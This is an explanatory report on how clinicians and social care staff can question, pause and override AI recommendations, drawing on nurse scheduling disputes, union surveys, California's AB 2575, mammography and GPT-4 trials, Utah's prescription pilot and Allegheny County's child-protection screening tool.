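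Sorting outputs by the harm an error could do makes the task more manageable. If ten of the 60 could seriously hurt someone, the nurse might spend five minutes on each of those and 15 seconds on each of the others, just over an hour in total. She would miss more of the minor errors, and the manager would still have to make room for that hour in the rota.

Time targets can take away the time staff need to question a recommendation. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former nurses on Kaiser's advice line said that managers routinely criticise calls longer than 15 minutes and that call time affects monthly performance scores. One of them, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, stayed on the phone for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police arrived, knowing that the call would distort her average for weeks. She had not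 seen anyone lose their job over long calls. Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance. These nurses were not rejecting AI recommendations, but detecting a wrong one often takes the extra questions that lengthen a call.

### Who is on the shift

Some American hospitals now use software to draft the rota, which gives it some influence over whether staff have time to question other software. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) examines this for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Wells and Park listed the AI tools that nurses named in focus groups, added others from industry and news sources, and refined the list with feedback from a workshop. They left out older scores that add up points under fixed rules. They then studied three technologies closely: a scheduling program, a camera-based patient monitor and the charting tools in Epic's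 record system.

Wells and Park open with Susan, a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. She works a night she had asked to have off, because all week she could not find anyone with the power to override the scheduling system. During the shift she tries to make sense of AI-written chart summaries and AI-generated orders, looks for errors and suggests corrections. She has more control over the charting than over the rota, but somebody else still has to accept her corrections. Wells and Park also find that nurses often have no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error, which is a failure of tracing.

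HCA Healthcare, the largest American hospital chain, developed the scheduling program, Timpani, with the software company Palantir. Nurses in the study said it had made them work six shifts in a row, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). The Chinese news service Gelonghui (2026) reports that they also said requests for leave were ignored and one schedule left an intensive care unit badly short of staff.

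Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which summarises reporting by Wired, reports that some local managers could at first edit the AI's schedules. Nurses say that managers now have to refer problems to a central team in Nashville, which rules on appeals without speaking to anyone involved. Two nurses said that when the team refuses an appeal, attempts to swap the shift succeed only about half the time.

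HCA answers that nursing leaders, not the software, make the final scheduling decisions. A nurse coordinator who was among the first users of Timpani says in HCA's own magazine that it makes schedules easier to create and change. Michael Schlosser, an HCA executive, has written that it greatly reduced the hours managers spend on scheduling, reduced the use of expensive contract nurses and improved retention. Palantir has emphasised that its customers are responsible for their own data, policies and decisions.

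Some of these claims seem to conflict but are compatible. HCA says that Timpani schedules nurses to work on an average of 1% of the days they have asked to have off. Lee Barker, a nurse in Missouri, said that within a year almost everyone at the site had been scheduled to work on a day they had asked to have off. Both could be right, because a nurse who requested 100 days off over a year would, on average, work one of them. Similarly, Schlosser says that over 98% of schedules include a mix of skills and experience. Amber Retzloff, an experienced critical care nurse in Florida, recalled shifts on which all four of her colleagues were junior. Those shifts also had a mix of experience, but she recalled delaying care for the sickest patients to help her colleagues with milder cases.

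Some of the nurses who spoke to Wired were union leaders, and the union at Barker's hospital has filed a formal grievance about Timpani. Focus groups and interviews can show how nurses end up with no usable way to challenge a schedule, but not how many do.

### A usable control and a safe fallback

A survey by National Nurses United, a large American union that campaigns for limits on AI, gives a rough idea of how often nurses cannot override AI. Becker's Hospital Review reported the results in 2023. Of the 1,042 nurses surveyed, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Within that group, 17% could override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% could not override it at all. So about 7% of all the nurses surveyed had received such a prompt and could not override it.

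In a later survey, described in National Nurses United's *Risky Business*, about half the nurses said their employers used AI to calculate acuity, or how much nursing a patient needs. About two-thirds said the result did not match their own assessment, and 29% said they could not override it. Advisory Board (2024) reports that 40% of nurses whose workplaces used automated predictions of patients' outcomes, complications or discharge needs could not change the scores. Nurses with complaints were probably more likely to answer a union's survey, so the true shares may be lower.

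Staff do not always need the power to change a score. A nurse who cannot edit a patient's risk score may still be free to treat him differently from what it suggests, and keeping the original score lets the hospital check how well the model performs. For most clinical scores, a better control is a field beside the number where a nurse can record her own assessment and reason for the next person to see. But if the hospital uses an acuity score to set staffing automatically, a comment will not change the number of nurses, so somebody on the ward needs the power to do so. Australia's home care assessors have the same problem when they can edit the answers but not the funding level.

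Staff who reject an output also need a safe alternative. The woman in Nevada still needed treatment, so a doctor had to choose another drug. In a care home that relies on acoustic monitors at night, the fallback is for a care worker to open doors and look. If the manager has cut the night staff from three people to one because of the monitors, that fallback no longer exists. Keeping enough staff to work without the software reduces the savings from buying it, and an accurate business case would include that cost.

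It is easier to stop using a system when the old one is still running, as a pilot at UC Davis showed. In 2023 the hospital began testing BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs, on its bone marrow transplant unit, and kept its existing monitors in place. Beebe, who worked there, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that nurses usually noticed very sick patients sooner than the sensor did. The hospital stopped using the sensor after about a year, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage, and patients lost no monitoring they depended on.

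### Protection from reprisal

In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, California State Assembly member Liz Ortega describes a "double bind" in which health workers are blamed if they follow a wrong AI output and risk retaliation if they override it. Her bill, AB 2575, would have stopped employers from punishing staff solely for overriding AI within their scope of practice. It would also have required a written notice telling staff that they may override AI, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026). Such a notice might have settled Beebe's doubt about what the rules allowed.

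A coalition of hospitals, physicians and insurers opposed the bill. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) argues that the bill would have let workers reject potentially life-saving information without review, and exposed employers to liability for correcting a clinician's mistake through peer review or discipline. Ortega replied that staff would still have to meet the standard of care, and planned to amend the bill to clarify that employers could discipline them for other reasons.

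Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on September 30, 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he objected because the bill would have required the state's labour commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards. He signed another bill that requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement. California has therefore strengthened the duty to leave decisions with clinicians, but it has not added the proposed protection for clinicians who disagree with the software. Existing law still governs who is liable when a patient is harmed.

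Overriding an AI recommendation can injure a patient, so somebody should review overrides. But if an employer investigates harmful overrides and ignores harmful acceptances, accepting every recommendation is safest for a nurse's career. Clinical colleagues should judge both by the same standard, based on what the nurse could have known at the time.

Monitoring makes the authority to override more important. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) covers a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking. Software that records overrides for safety reviews can just as easily rank staff by how often they disagree with the AI.

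People who question the system itself may need protection too. Angelique Russell, a former data science manager at HCA, sued the company in July 2026, alleging that it fired her for raising concerns about Timpani and routinely deleted data needed to audit the tool. HCA had not formally responded in court by early October. It rejects claims that the tool is designed to cut staffing at patients' expense.

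### A target that punishes disagreement

nH Predict is software that estimates how long an older patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit after leaving hospital. A subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used it for patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose in place of the government's own insurance. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%. Staff who missed the target reportedly risked discipline or dismissal.

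For a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to a whole caseload, a member of staff with 20 such patients would have a margin of four days across 400 forecast days. One woman who needed an extra week because of an infected wound would put the caseload over the target, unless another patient went home early. Even when a forecast is well calibrated, actual stays vary around it by far more than 1%. Under such a target, staff could be almost unable to use their formal right to disagree with the forecast.

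UnitedHealth replied in 2023 that it did not use the tool to decide coverage. It said the forecast was a guide to the care a patient might need, and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Even if staff made every decision on those criteria, a target could still have influenced them.

Patients' families sued in the same month. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) describes a class action that could involve thousands of people in 21 states. Online posts often repeat the lawsuit's claim that the tool has a 90% error rate. The complaint bases this figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Those who do probably have unusually strong cases, so the figure is weak evidence of how accurate the other decisions were.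 It does suggest that many patients with good grounds for appeal never have their denials reviewed.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let two based on the insurance contract proceed. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026) that the case had forced the company to turn over internal information by late September 2026. The plaintiffs have not yet proved their allegations, but that information could show whether the target existed as STAT described it and what happened to staff who missed it.

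### Losing the skill, or never learning it

Permission and time are of little use to someone who can no longer do the task unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this problem arose at four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points had an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

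Doctors who had grown used to the software may have searched less carefully without it. But the study was observational, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 at the same time, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with the software, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before it was introduced. Since trials have generally found that such software raises detection, this suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed, although growing reliance could also have affected the assisted examinations.

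The study covered only 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Three months seems too short for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may just have become less attentive for a while. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare how both groups perform without it.

Trainees who have always used the software may never acquire the skills that a veteran who relies on it could recover. Some medical educators call this "never-skilling". The evidence for it is thin. Jeff Breslin, who has trained nurses in Michigan for years, told the Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. That is one trainer's impression, though it fits the experiments in which less experienced radiologists were more easily misled.

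Loss of skill could also make the software work less well. Researchers at Columbia University built a warning system called Concern, which estimates a patient's risk partly from how often nurses check on the patient and what they write, such as "seems off". Early results suggested that it warned of deterioration 5 to 26 hours sooner than usual methods. It works because nurses notice problems before the vital signs change. If nurses came to rely on the score and made fewer extra checks, the system would have less information for estimating risk.

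Clinicians could maintain their skills by regularly practising without the software, but if the software improves detection, the patients they examine without it would get worse care. Practising on recorded examinations and simulated cases avoids this problem. A trainee could work through 50 recorded colonoscopies alone, then compare her findings with those of the software and an expert. A hospital could also set a minimum unaided score for anyone whose job includes overriding the software.

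### Designing a pause and an escalation route

In its *Proposed Policy Positions*, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) argues that a clinician's check of the output is not enough. It divides oversight into four "loops", in which people design the tool, use it with patients, approve its deployment, and monitor it afterwards. A pause happens during use, but it works only if people in the other three loops have prepared for it. Managers have to decide in advance what staff may stop, who will respond, and what care the person receives during the pause.

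Here is how that might look for a sepsis alert on a ward and for software that proposes cutting an older man's home care. The time limits are illustrative.

| | Sepsis alert | Cut from 20 to 12 hours of home care a week |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pause it | Any nurse caring for the patient | The man, a relative, a care worker or his social worker |
| What stops | The disputed treatment, such as fluids | The cut |
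| What continues | Observations, tests and all other treatment | The existing 20 hours |
| Who decides | A named physician on duty | A senior social worker with power to set the hours |
| Time limit | 5 minutes | 5 working days |
| If nobody answers | The rapid response team takes the call | The 20 hours continue and the head of service takes the case |

The time limits differ because delay has different consequences in each case. Untreated sepsis can kill within hours, so a pause there has to be short and must never stop the rest of the patient's care. A few more days of home care cost the council some money, but wrongly cutting it could leave the man unable to get out of bed. Continuing the existing hours also prevents the council from reducing his care just by delaying its answer.

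Hart's dispute shows why the route should lead to someone other than the person who gave the order. The nurse would press one button, choose a reason such as "wrong data" or "unsafe for this patient", and reach the physician directly. She would only need to say what worried her, not prove that the software was wrong. The physician would then record a brief reason for the decision, whether or not it matched the software's recommendation.

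Answering nurses' pauses takes up senior staff's time. If a ward has 40 alerts a day and nurses pause one in ten, physicians spend 20 minutes a day answering, at five minutes each. If nurses pause half of them, physicians spend 100 minutes, and the better response is to fix the alert. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, makes a related point in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026). He says a specialist in nursing software can explain how an alert moves through the record system, but hospitals also need a triage nurse to explain what happens when it arrives in the middle of an assessment.

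Each month, a group that includes bedside staff would review the pauses and a random sample of accepted recommendations. If several pauses had the same cause, such as fluids for dialysis patients, the group would have to change the protocol or switch off that part of it by a fixed date. Managers would not receive individual override rates. The hospital should also test the route on a Sunday at 3 a.m., with the usual number of staff on duty, and time how long a physician takes to answer.

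## When overriding improves decisions, and how to test it

A hospital can give staff the time, authority and protection to override its software and still find that their overrides make care worse. Whether overrides help depends on how often the software is right and how well staff can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bone is broken, and is right in a share *a* of cases. Staff override a share *s* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always gives the right one, and overriding a right one always creates an error. Overrides therefore correct s(1 − a) of all cases and spoil fa of them:

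change in accuracy = s(1 − a) − fa

If software reads 1,000 X-rays with an accuracy of 90% (a = 0.9), it gets 900 right and 100 wrong. If staff correct half of its errors (s = 0.5) but wrongly override a tenth of its right answers (f = 0.1), they fix 50 errors and introduce 90, so accuracy falls to 86%. Staff are five times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, but right answers are nine times as common. Overriding raises accuracy only if s ÷ f is greater than a ÷ (1 − a), which is 9 in this case.

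That requirement gets harder to meet as software becomes more accurate. At 98% accuracy the ratio has to exceed 49, so staff who catch half the errors can override only about 1% of the right answers before they do more harm than good. A team whose overrides helped with an old version could do harm with a new one, even if the team works the same way.

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, but errors are rarely equally harmful. In the X-ray example, staff make 90 right answers wrong and correct 50 wrong ones, so overriding is still worthwhile if an uncorrected AI error does more than 1.8 times (90 ÷ 50) as much harm as a wrongful override.

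The harm from a mistaken override also depends on its direction. At Stanford's threshold, about 80% of deterioration alerts are false alarms, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would be right about 80% of the time. But dismissing them all would be worthwhile only if a needless discussion did more than a quarter as much harm as ignoring a patient who was about to deteriorate, which is implausible. Calling for help when the software has flagged nothing does little harm if the nurse is wrong, so hospitals can allow that kind of override freely.

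With more than two options, the formula overstates the benefit, because a doctor who rightly rejects one dose may choose another wrong one. In that case, *s* should count only the wrong outputs that staff replace with right ones. The formula also applies only to questions with a correct answer, so it doesn't cover overrides based on a patient's priorities, such as the violin maker's.

### Clinicians, AI and both together

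Early trials with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, gave the first strong evidence that a doctor using an AI system might not do better than the system alone. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial on treatment and other management decisions, GPT-4 improved physicians' scores, but they still did no better than the model alone.

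Physicians were willing to change their answers after consulting GPT-4 in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). The 50 physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain and answered four questions, then could revise their answers after consulting the model. Scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. Before consulting GPT-4, only 12% had correctly answered the most urgent question, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to an emergency department. GPT-4 had an advantage because its written version of the case described a subtle abnormality that physicians had to spot on a heart tracing.

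In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether physicians would score higher if the AI were set up to work with them more collaboratively. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the clinician, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and comment on each diagnosis. Seventy physicians used it on the same cases as in the 2024 trial, either before or after forming their own view. Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they used it after forming their own view and 85% when they used it before. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the score of physicians who used it before forming their own view.

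Everett and colleagues could see what each physician in the second-opinion group changed. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, out of four points, rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12. The increases totaled 102 points and the decreases 13, so accepting advice helped far more than it hurt. But the AI-alone average came from only 30 answers to six cases, and the trial was too small to detect a modest difference between consulting the AI first and consulting it second.

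*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated) used a newer model and more realistic cases. Its 100 cases came from questions that Stanford's primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and expert physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. The AI systems that the study focused on made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% if the doctor did nothing. Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending an essential test.

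In April 2026, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of these cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. They did better when they had access to AI, but still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Those who used it sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case, which means few of them questioned it at length.

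Leaving out good advice is also an override, even though nobody actively rejects it or records a reason. Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The physicians therefore knew useful things that the model had missed. Software could include the model's suggestions in the draft plan by default, so that doctors would have to delete any they reject. The study did not test this design, which would reduce accidental omissions but also make harmful suggestions easier to accept.

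The scoring may exaggerate the gap between physicians and AI. It penalised plans for omitting advice a doctor might give without writing down, such as when to come back, and it ignored the cost of extra tests. *AI Consilium* by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) cites reviews from the same year in which clinicians with language models did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied widely, and some studies were at risk of bias.

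These trials are good evidence for giving doctors AI advice and against assuming that a doctor's final edit improves that advice. They are weaker evidence for leaving the doctor out, because the AI-alone scores depend on somebody having already spoken to the patient and decided which facts to record in each written case.

The reviewer can also be another AI model. Wu and colleagues found that having one strong model review another's answer could reduce errors, especially when the two came from different companies and so made somewhat different mistakes. A second model might catch a missed blood test more reliably than a tired doctor would, but it could not take responsibility for the decision.

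### Mammograms with one reader

Breast screening has the best evidence for reducing human review. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard practice or AI-supported reading, in which software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

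*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% and raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

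*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI support as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result just met that standard, but it does not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

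The trial supports removing the second radiologist from most mammograms, but a radiologist still read every scan, so it did not test using AI alone. In AJMC, Gommers likewise concludes only that the results could justify using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists and free them for other work.

The result is also specific to one version of the software. *Performance across different versions* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past scans. Of the cancers that screening had found, the older version gave 87.1% the top score and the newer one 93.5%. Under the trial's rules, an update would therefore change which women get a second reader. A screening service should test each new version on its own past scans before switching.

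### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further with less evidence. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first American state to let a chatbot, Doctronic, renew prescriptions without a doctor. State and federal laws do not technically allow this, but *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah officials waived the requirements and that the Food and Drug Administration, the federal regulator of medicines and medical devices, signalled that it did not plan to intervene. By July 2026, the state's medical board wanted the pilot halted.

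Utah's Doctronic pilot went ahead, and the state released early results in October. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that reviewing physicians agreed with Doctronic's recommendations in 91% of cases at first and in 97% after a second review. The state plans to reduce human oversight in stages if the results meet its safety thresholds. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Some of the newer pilots cover refills for chronic disease and first prescriptions for acne.

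The 97% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two physicians would agree about the same renewals, and whether the second reviewers knew what Doctronic had recommended, since that could have influenced them. The system would be very safe if the remaining 3% were patients it had unnecessarily referred to a doctor, but if they were patients whose renewed drugs were damaging their kidneys, there would be 300 of them in every 10,000 renewals.

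Even perfect agreement would not show what happens to patients afterwards. A doctor renewing a blood pressure drug may notice that the patient has lost weight or become forgetful, and a chatbot may never ask. But a patient who cannot get an appointment may run out of the drug. A trial could compare Doctronic with ordinary renewals by counting missed doses, hospital admissions and serious side effects. Until such a trial is done, the results justify continuing with close review of routine renewals. They are not evidence about first prescriptions, which require a diagnosis.

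A common recommendation is to match the amount of review to the risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that staff might only need to audit administrative tasks afterwards, but should have stronger checks before diagnostic and treatment decisions take effect. This is a sensible default where nobody has tested the alternatives, but MASAI shows that high stakes do not always require the same amount of review. Missing a cancer is serious, but Sweden could safely use fewer readings because researchers had compared both arrangements on an outcome that everyone accepts. Few decisions in social care, and especially in child protection, allow such a comparison.

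### Why an override rate is not a test

Hospitals can easily count how often staff override a system, but the count alone does not show whether the system or the staff are any good. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, describe a hypothetical clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. A careful clinician using an excellent system might have the same record. In these invented examples, staff always accept 95% of the software's yes-or-no answers:

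| | Software right | Wrong answers overridden | Right answers overridden | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent software, perfect reviewer | 95% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Excellent software, reviewer who overrides only right answers | 95% | 0% | 5.3% | 90% |
| Weaker software, reviewer who overrides at random | 80% | 5% | 5% | 77% |

A high override rate is just as ambiguous. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. The clinicians could have been dismissing useless alerts, or ignoring important ones because they received so many alerts overall. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, because it may mean an update has broken something or staff have stopped reading the output.

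### Better tests

A simulation can measure *s* and *f* directly. The hospital gives staff realistic cases, including some with recommendations it knows are wrong, as Festor and colleagues did with sepsis doses. The test must also include correct recommendations, because otherwise a nurse who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Nobody should plant wrong advice in a real patient's care unless another person is certain to stop it in time.

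Small tests give imprecise results. If staff reject half the wrong recommendations, the margin of error on that share is about 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of wrong recommendations. With 20 wrong recommendations, the margin is about 22 percentage points either way, so the true share could plausibly be from 28% to 72%. That range is too wide for a hospital to rank individual nurses on 20 cases each. With 100 wrong recommendations, the margin is about 10 points.

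Only cases with wrong recommendations count towards *n* when measuring *s*. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, which may be realistic, staff need to review 400 cases to see 20 errors. A hospital could split these among 40 people, with ten cases each. If half the recommendations were wrong, 40 cases would be enough, but staff would probably be more suspicious than they are in their normal work.

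Blind second review tests decisions about real patients. Independent clinicians judge a sample of past cases without seeing the software's answer or what the original staff decided. Suppose staff accepted 950 of the software's 1,000 yes-or-no answers and overrode 50. The reviewers examine all 50 overrides and a random sample of 100 acceptances. They conclude that 30 overrides were right, 20 were wrong, and 4 of the 100 acceptances were wrong.

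The overrides improved 30 decisions and worsened 20, raising accuracy by one percentage point. The hospital can learn this from the overrides alone, but it also needs to review acceptances to find the errors staff missed. Four errors in 100 reviewed acceptances suggest about 38 among all 950, so staff caught 30 of roughly 68 errors, or 44%. But the true error rate among acceptances could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%, so staff may have caught between a quarter and three-quarters of the errors. Reviewers also make mistakes, so a second reviewer should judge disputed cases.

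The time staff spend on each decision can show that they are not reviewing the AI's recommendations. If staff typically approve a three-page summary after eight seconds, they are not reading it. A longer time is weaker evidence that they are reading it, because a nurse may have left the screen open while helping someone. Timing data are more useful for finding overloaded teams than for judging individuals, who would soon learn to wait before clicking.

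Outcomes after overrides matter most but are easy to misread. If patients die more often after doctors override the software, the overrides may be harmful, or doctors may override it mainly for their sickest patients. Singh and colleagues warn that a patient who goes into hospital after an override might have done so anyway. Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences between patients. Random assignment is more reliable. For instance, a trial could randomly choose which wards can override a recommendation immediately and which must first get a colleague's opinion.

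Hospitals also need separate results for different groups of patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital or for one group. Staff might correct the software's errors for patients who can explain their symptoms but miss them for patients who need an interpreter. In the chest pain experiment, Goh and colleagues found that AI advice raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for both the white man and the Black woman, so the gap between them did not change. With only 25 physicians in each group and a single case, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. If a hospital compares two groups using 20 wrong recommendations for each, the margin of error on the difference is about 31 percentage points.

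Much of this testing can happen before the software affects anyone's care. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends starting with a silent phase, in which the software runs but staff do not see its output. A hospital can then compare the software's answers with staff's unaided decisions. The paper next recommends a small pilot in which staff record why they override the software, followed by a study comparing outcomes for patients treated with and without it.

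Testing may stop once the software is in use. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch. Some may have had one without reporting it, and 12 studies cannot show what most hospitals do. *From Algorithm to Bedside* claims more broadly that most clinical AI tools get no systematic re-evaluation after deployment, and notes that this work rarely has funding.

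Reviewing each output as it appears cannot replace this testing. A nurse who sees six patients a day is unlikely to notice that the error rate has risen from 4% to 7%. Somebody with access to all the cases has to look for such changes, and needs the power to suspend the software.

### Training software on overrides

Overrides contain information that could improve the software. Singh and colleagues at the company Altitude propose using them as training data. Developers already train language models on people's choices between two answers. A doctor who replaces a recommendation makes a similar choice, but draws on expert knowledge and is treating a real patient, whose later health may show whether the choice was right.

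The proposal sorts overrides by cause, because each cause calls for a different response. If the doctor knows something that is missing from the record, the software needs better data. If she has the same facts but judges them differently, developers can use her choice to change how the software ranks treatments. If she is following a hospital protocol, developers should use the override to update what the software records about that protocol. If she has no time to counsel the patient that day, they should not treat the override as evidence about the treatment.

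The fifth cause is lack of skill or confidence. Singh and colleagues give the example of a drug that guidelines recommend for heart failure. If 35 of 50 clinicians refer patients to a specialist because they have never started anyone on the drug, ordinary training would count this as 35 votes against 15 and lead the software to stop recommending it. They call this "suppression bias". They propose giving more weight to clinicians whom the system estimates to be skilled at that kind of decision. With invented weights of 0.3 for the 35 inexperienced clinicians and 1 for the 15 skilled ones, the vote becomes 10.5 against 15, and the software keeps recommending the drug.

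These weights could also teach the software the mistakes of respected staff. The system estimates clinicians' skill partly from how well its current model of good treatment predicts their choices, so a doctor who is right when most colleagues are wrong may be rated as unskilled. If the most experienced doctors share a bad habit, giving their choices more weight spreads it faster. Singh and colleagues acknowledge both problems and would reject a trained model if the treatments it preferred led to worse outcomes. That check requires good outcome data and a way to separate a treatment's effect from the reasons doctors chose it.

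The software would also have to learn why a doctor disagreed. If the violin maker's oncologist rejects a drug to protect her hands and records no reason, the software may learn that the drug is worse for everyone with bowel cancer. Singh and colleagues would also let the value of a treatment depend on how the organisation is paid, to account for the influence of payment on doctors' choices. But this could teach the software to recommend whatever suits the organisation financially, and patients would have good reason to object if they knew.

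Software that learns from overrides could learn doctors' mistakes, and some of these would be hard to undo. Suppose doctors at one clinic refer too few patients to heart specialists and keep overriding the software's suggestions to refer more. The software learns to stop suggesting those referrals, which leaves the doctors nothing to override, and the falling override rate looks like progress. Singh and colleagues recommend checking which recommendations the system has stopped making, comparing the system with guidelines, and occasionally bringing back suggestions it now ranks low. They have not yet published results showing that software trained this way gives better advice.

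## Child protection, home care and social work records

Overrides are harder to test in social care, and staff there have had very different amounts of control over the systems they use. Screeners at an American child protection hotline can disagree with a risk score, though sometimes only with a supervisor's approval. Home care assessors in Arkansas and Idaho could not change the hours or budgets that formulas produced. British social workers can rewrite all of an AI-drafted record, if they have time to check it.

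### How the Allegheny Family Screening Tool works

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of possible child maltreatment to investigate. State law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the legal definition of child abuse. The tool therefore affects only the other reports, which mostly allege neglect and make up 85% of those studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

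When a teacher or neighbour calls, a screener writes down the allegation and looks up the family in the county's linked records. She then runs the tool, which uses hundreds of pieces of data about the children, their parents, others in the household and anyone accused of harming the children. The data include earlier reports to child protection, time in jail and contact with the courts, but not race.

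The county does not have a complete record of maltreatment, so the tool predicts a proxy, which Allegheny County (2019) describes as the likelihood that a child will later go into foster care. Specifically, the tool estimates the risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. The first version, used until late 2018, also predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Both outcomes depend on how neighbours, investigators and judges behave as well as on what happens to the child.

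The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and shows only the highest. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, give an example from the first version. One child scores 1 for another report and 15 for foster care, while a second child in the family scores 10 and 3. The screener sees only the 15, not which child or outcome it refers to.

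The screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. For most reports, both can disagree with the score. But if the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screen shows a high-risk notice instead of the number, and the county will investigate unless the supervisor explicitly approves closing the report. A low-risk notice recommends against investigating, but staff need no special approval to investigate anyway, so it is easier to override the tool to investigate a family than to close a report.

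The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, which prevents a high number from influencing what the investigator notices in the home.

The county still appears to be using the tool. Its undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as in use since August 2016. Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the third version, introduced in July 2019, was the most recent. Most of the evidence about how staff use the tool comes from earlier versions.

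### What screeners did with miscalculated scores

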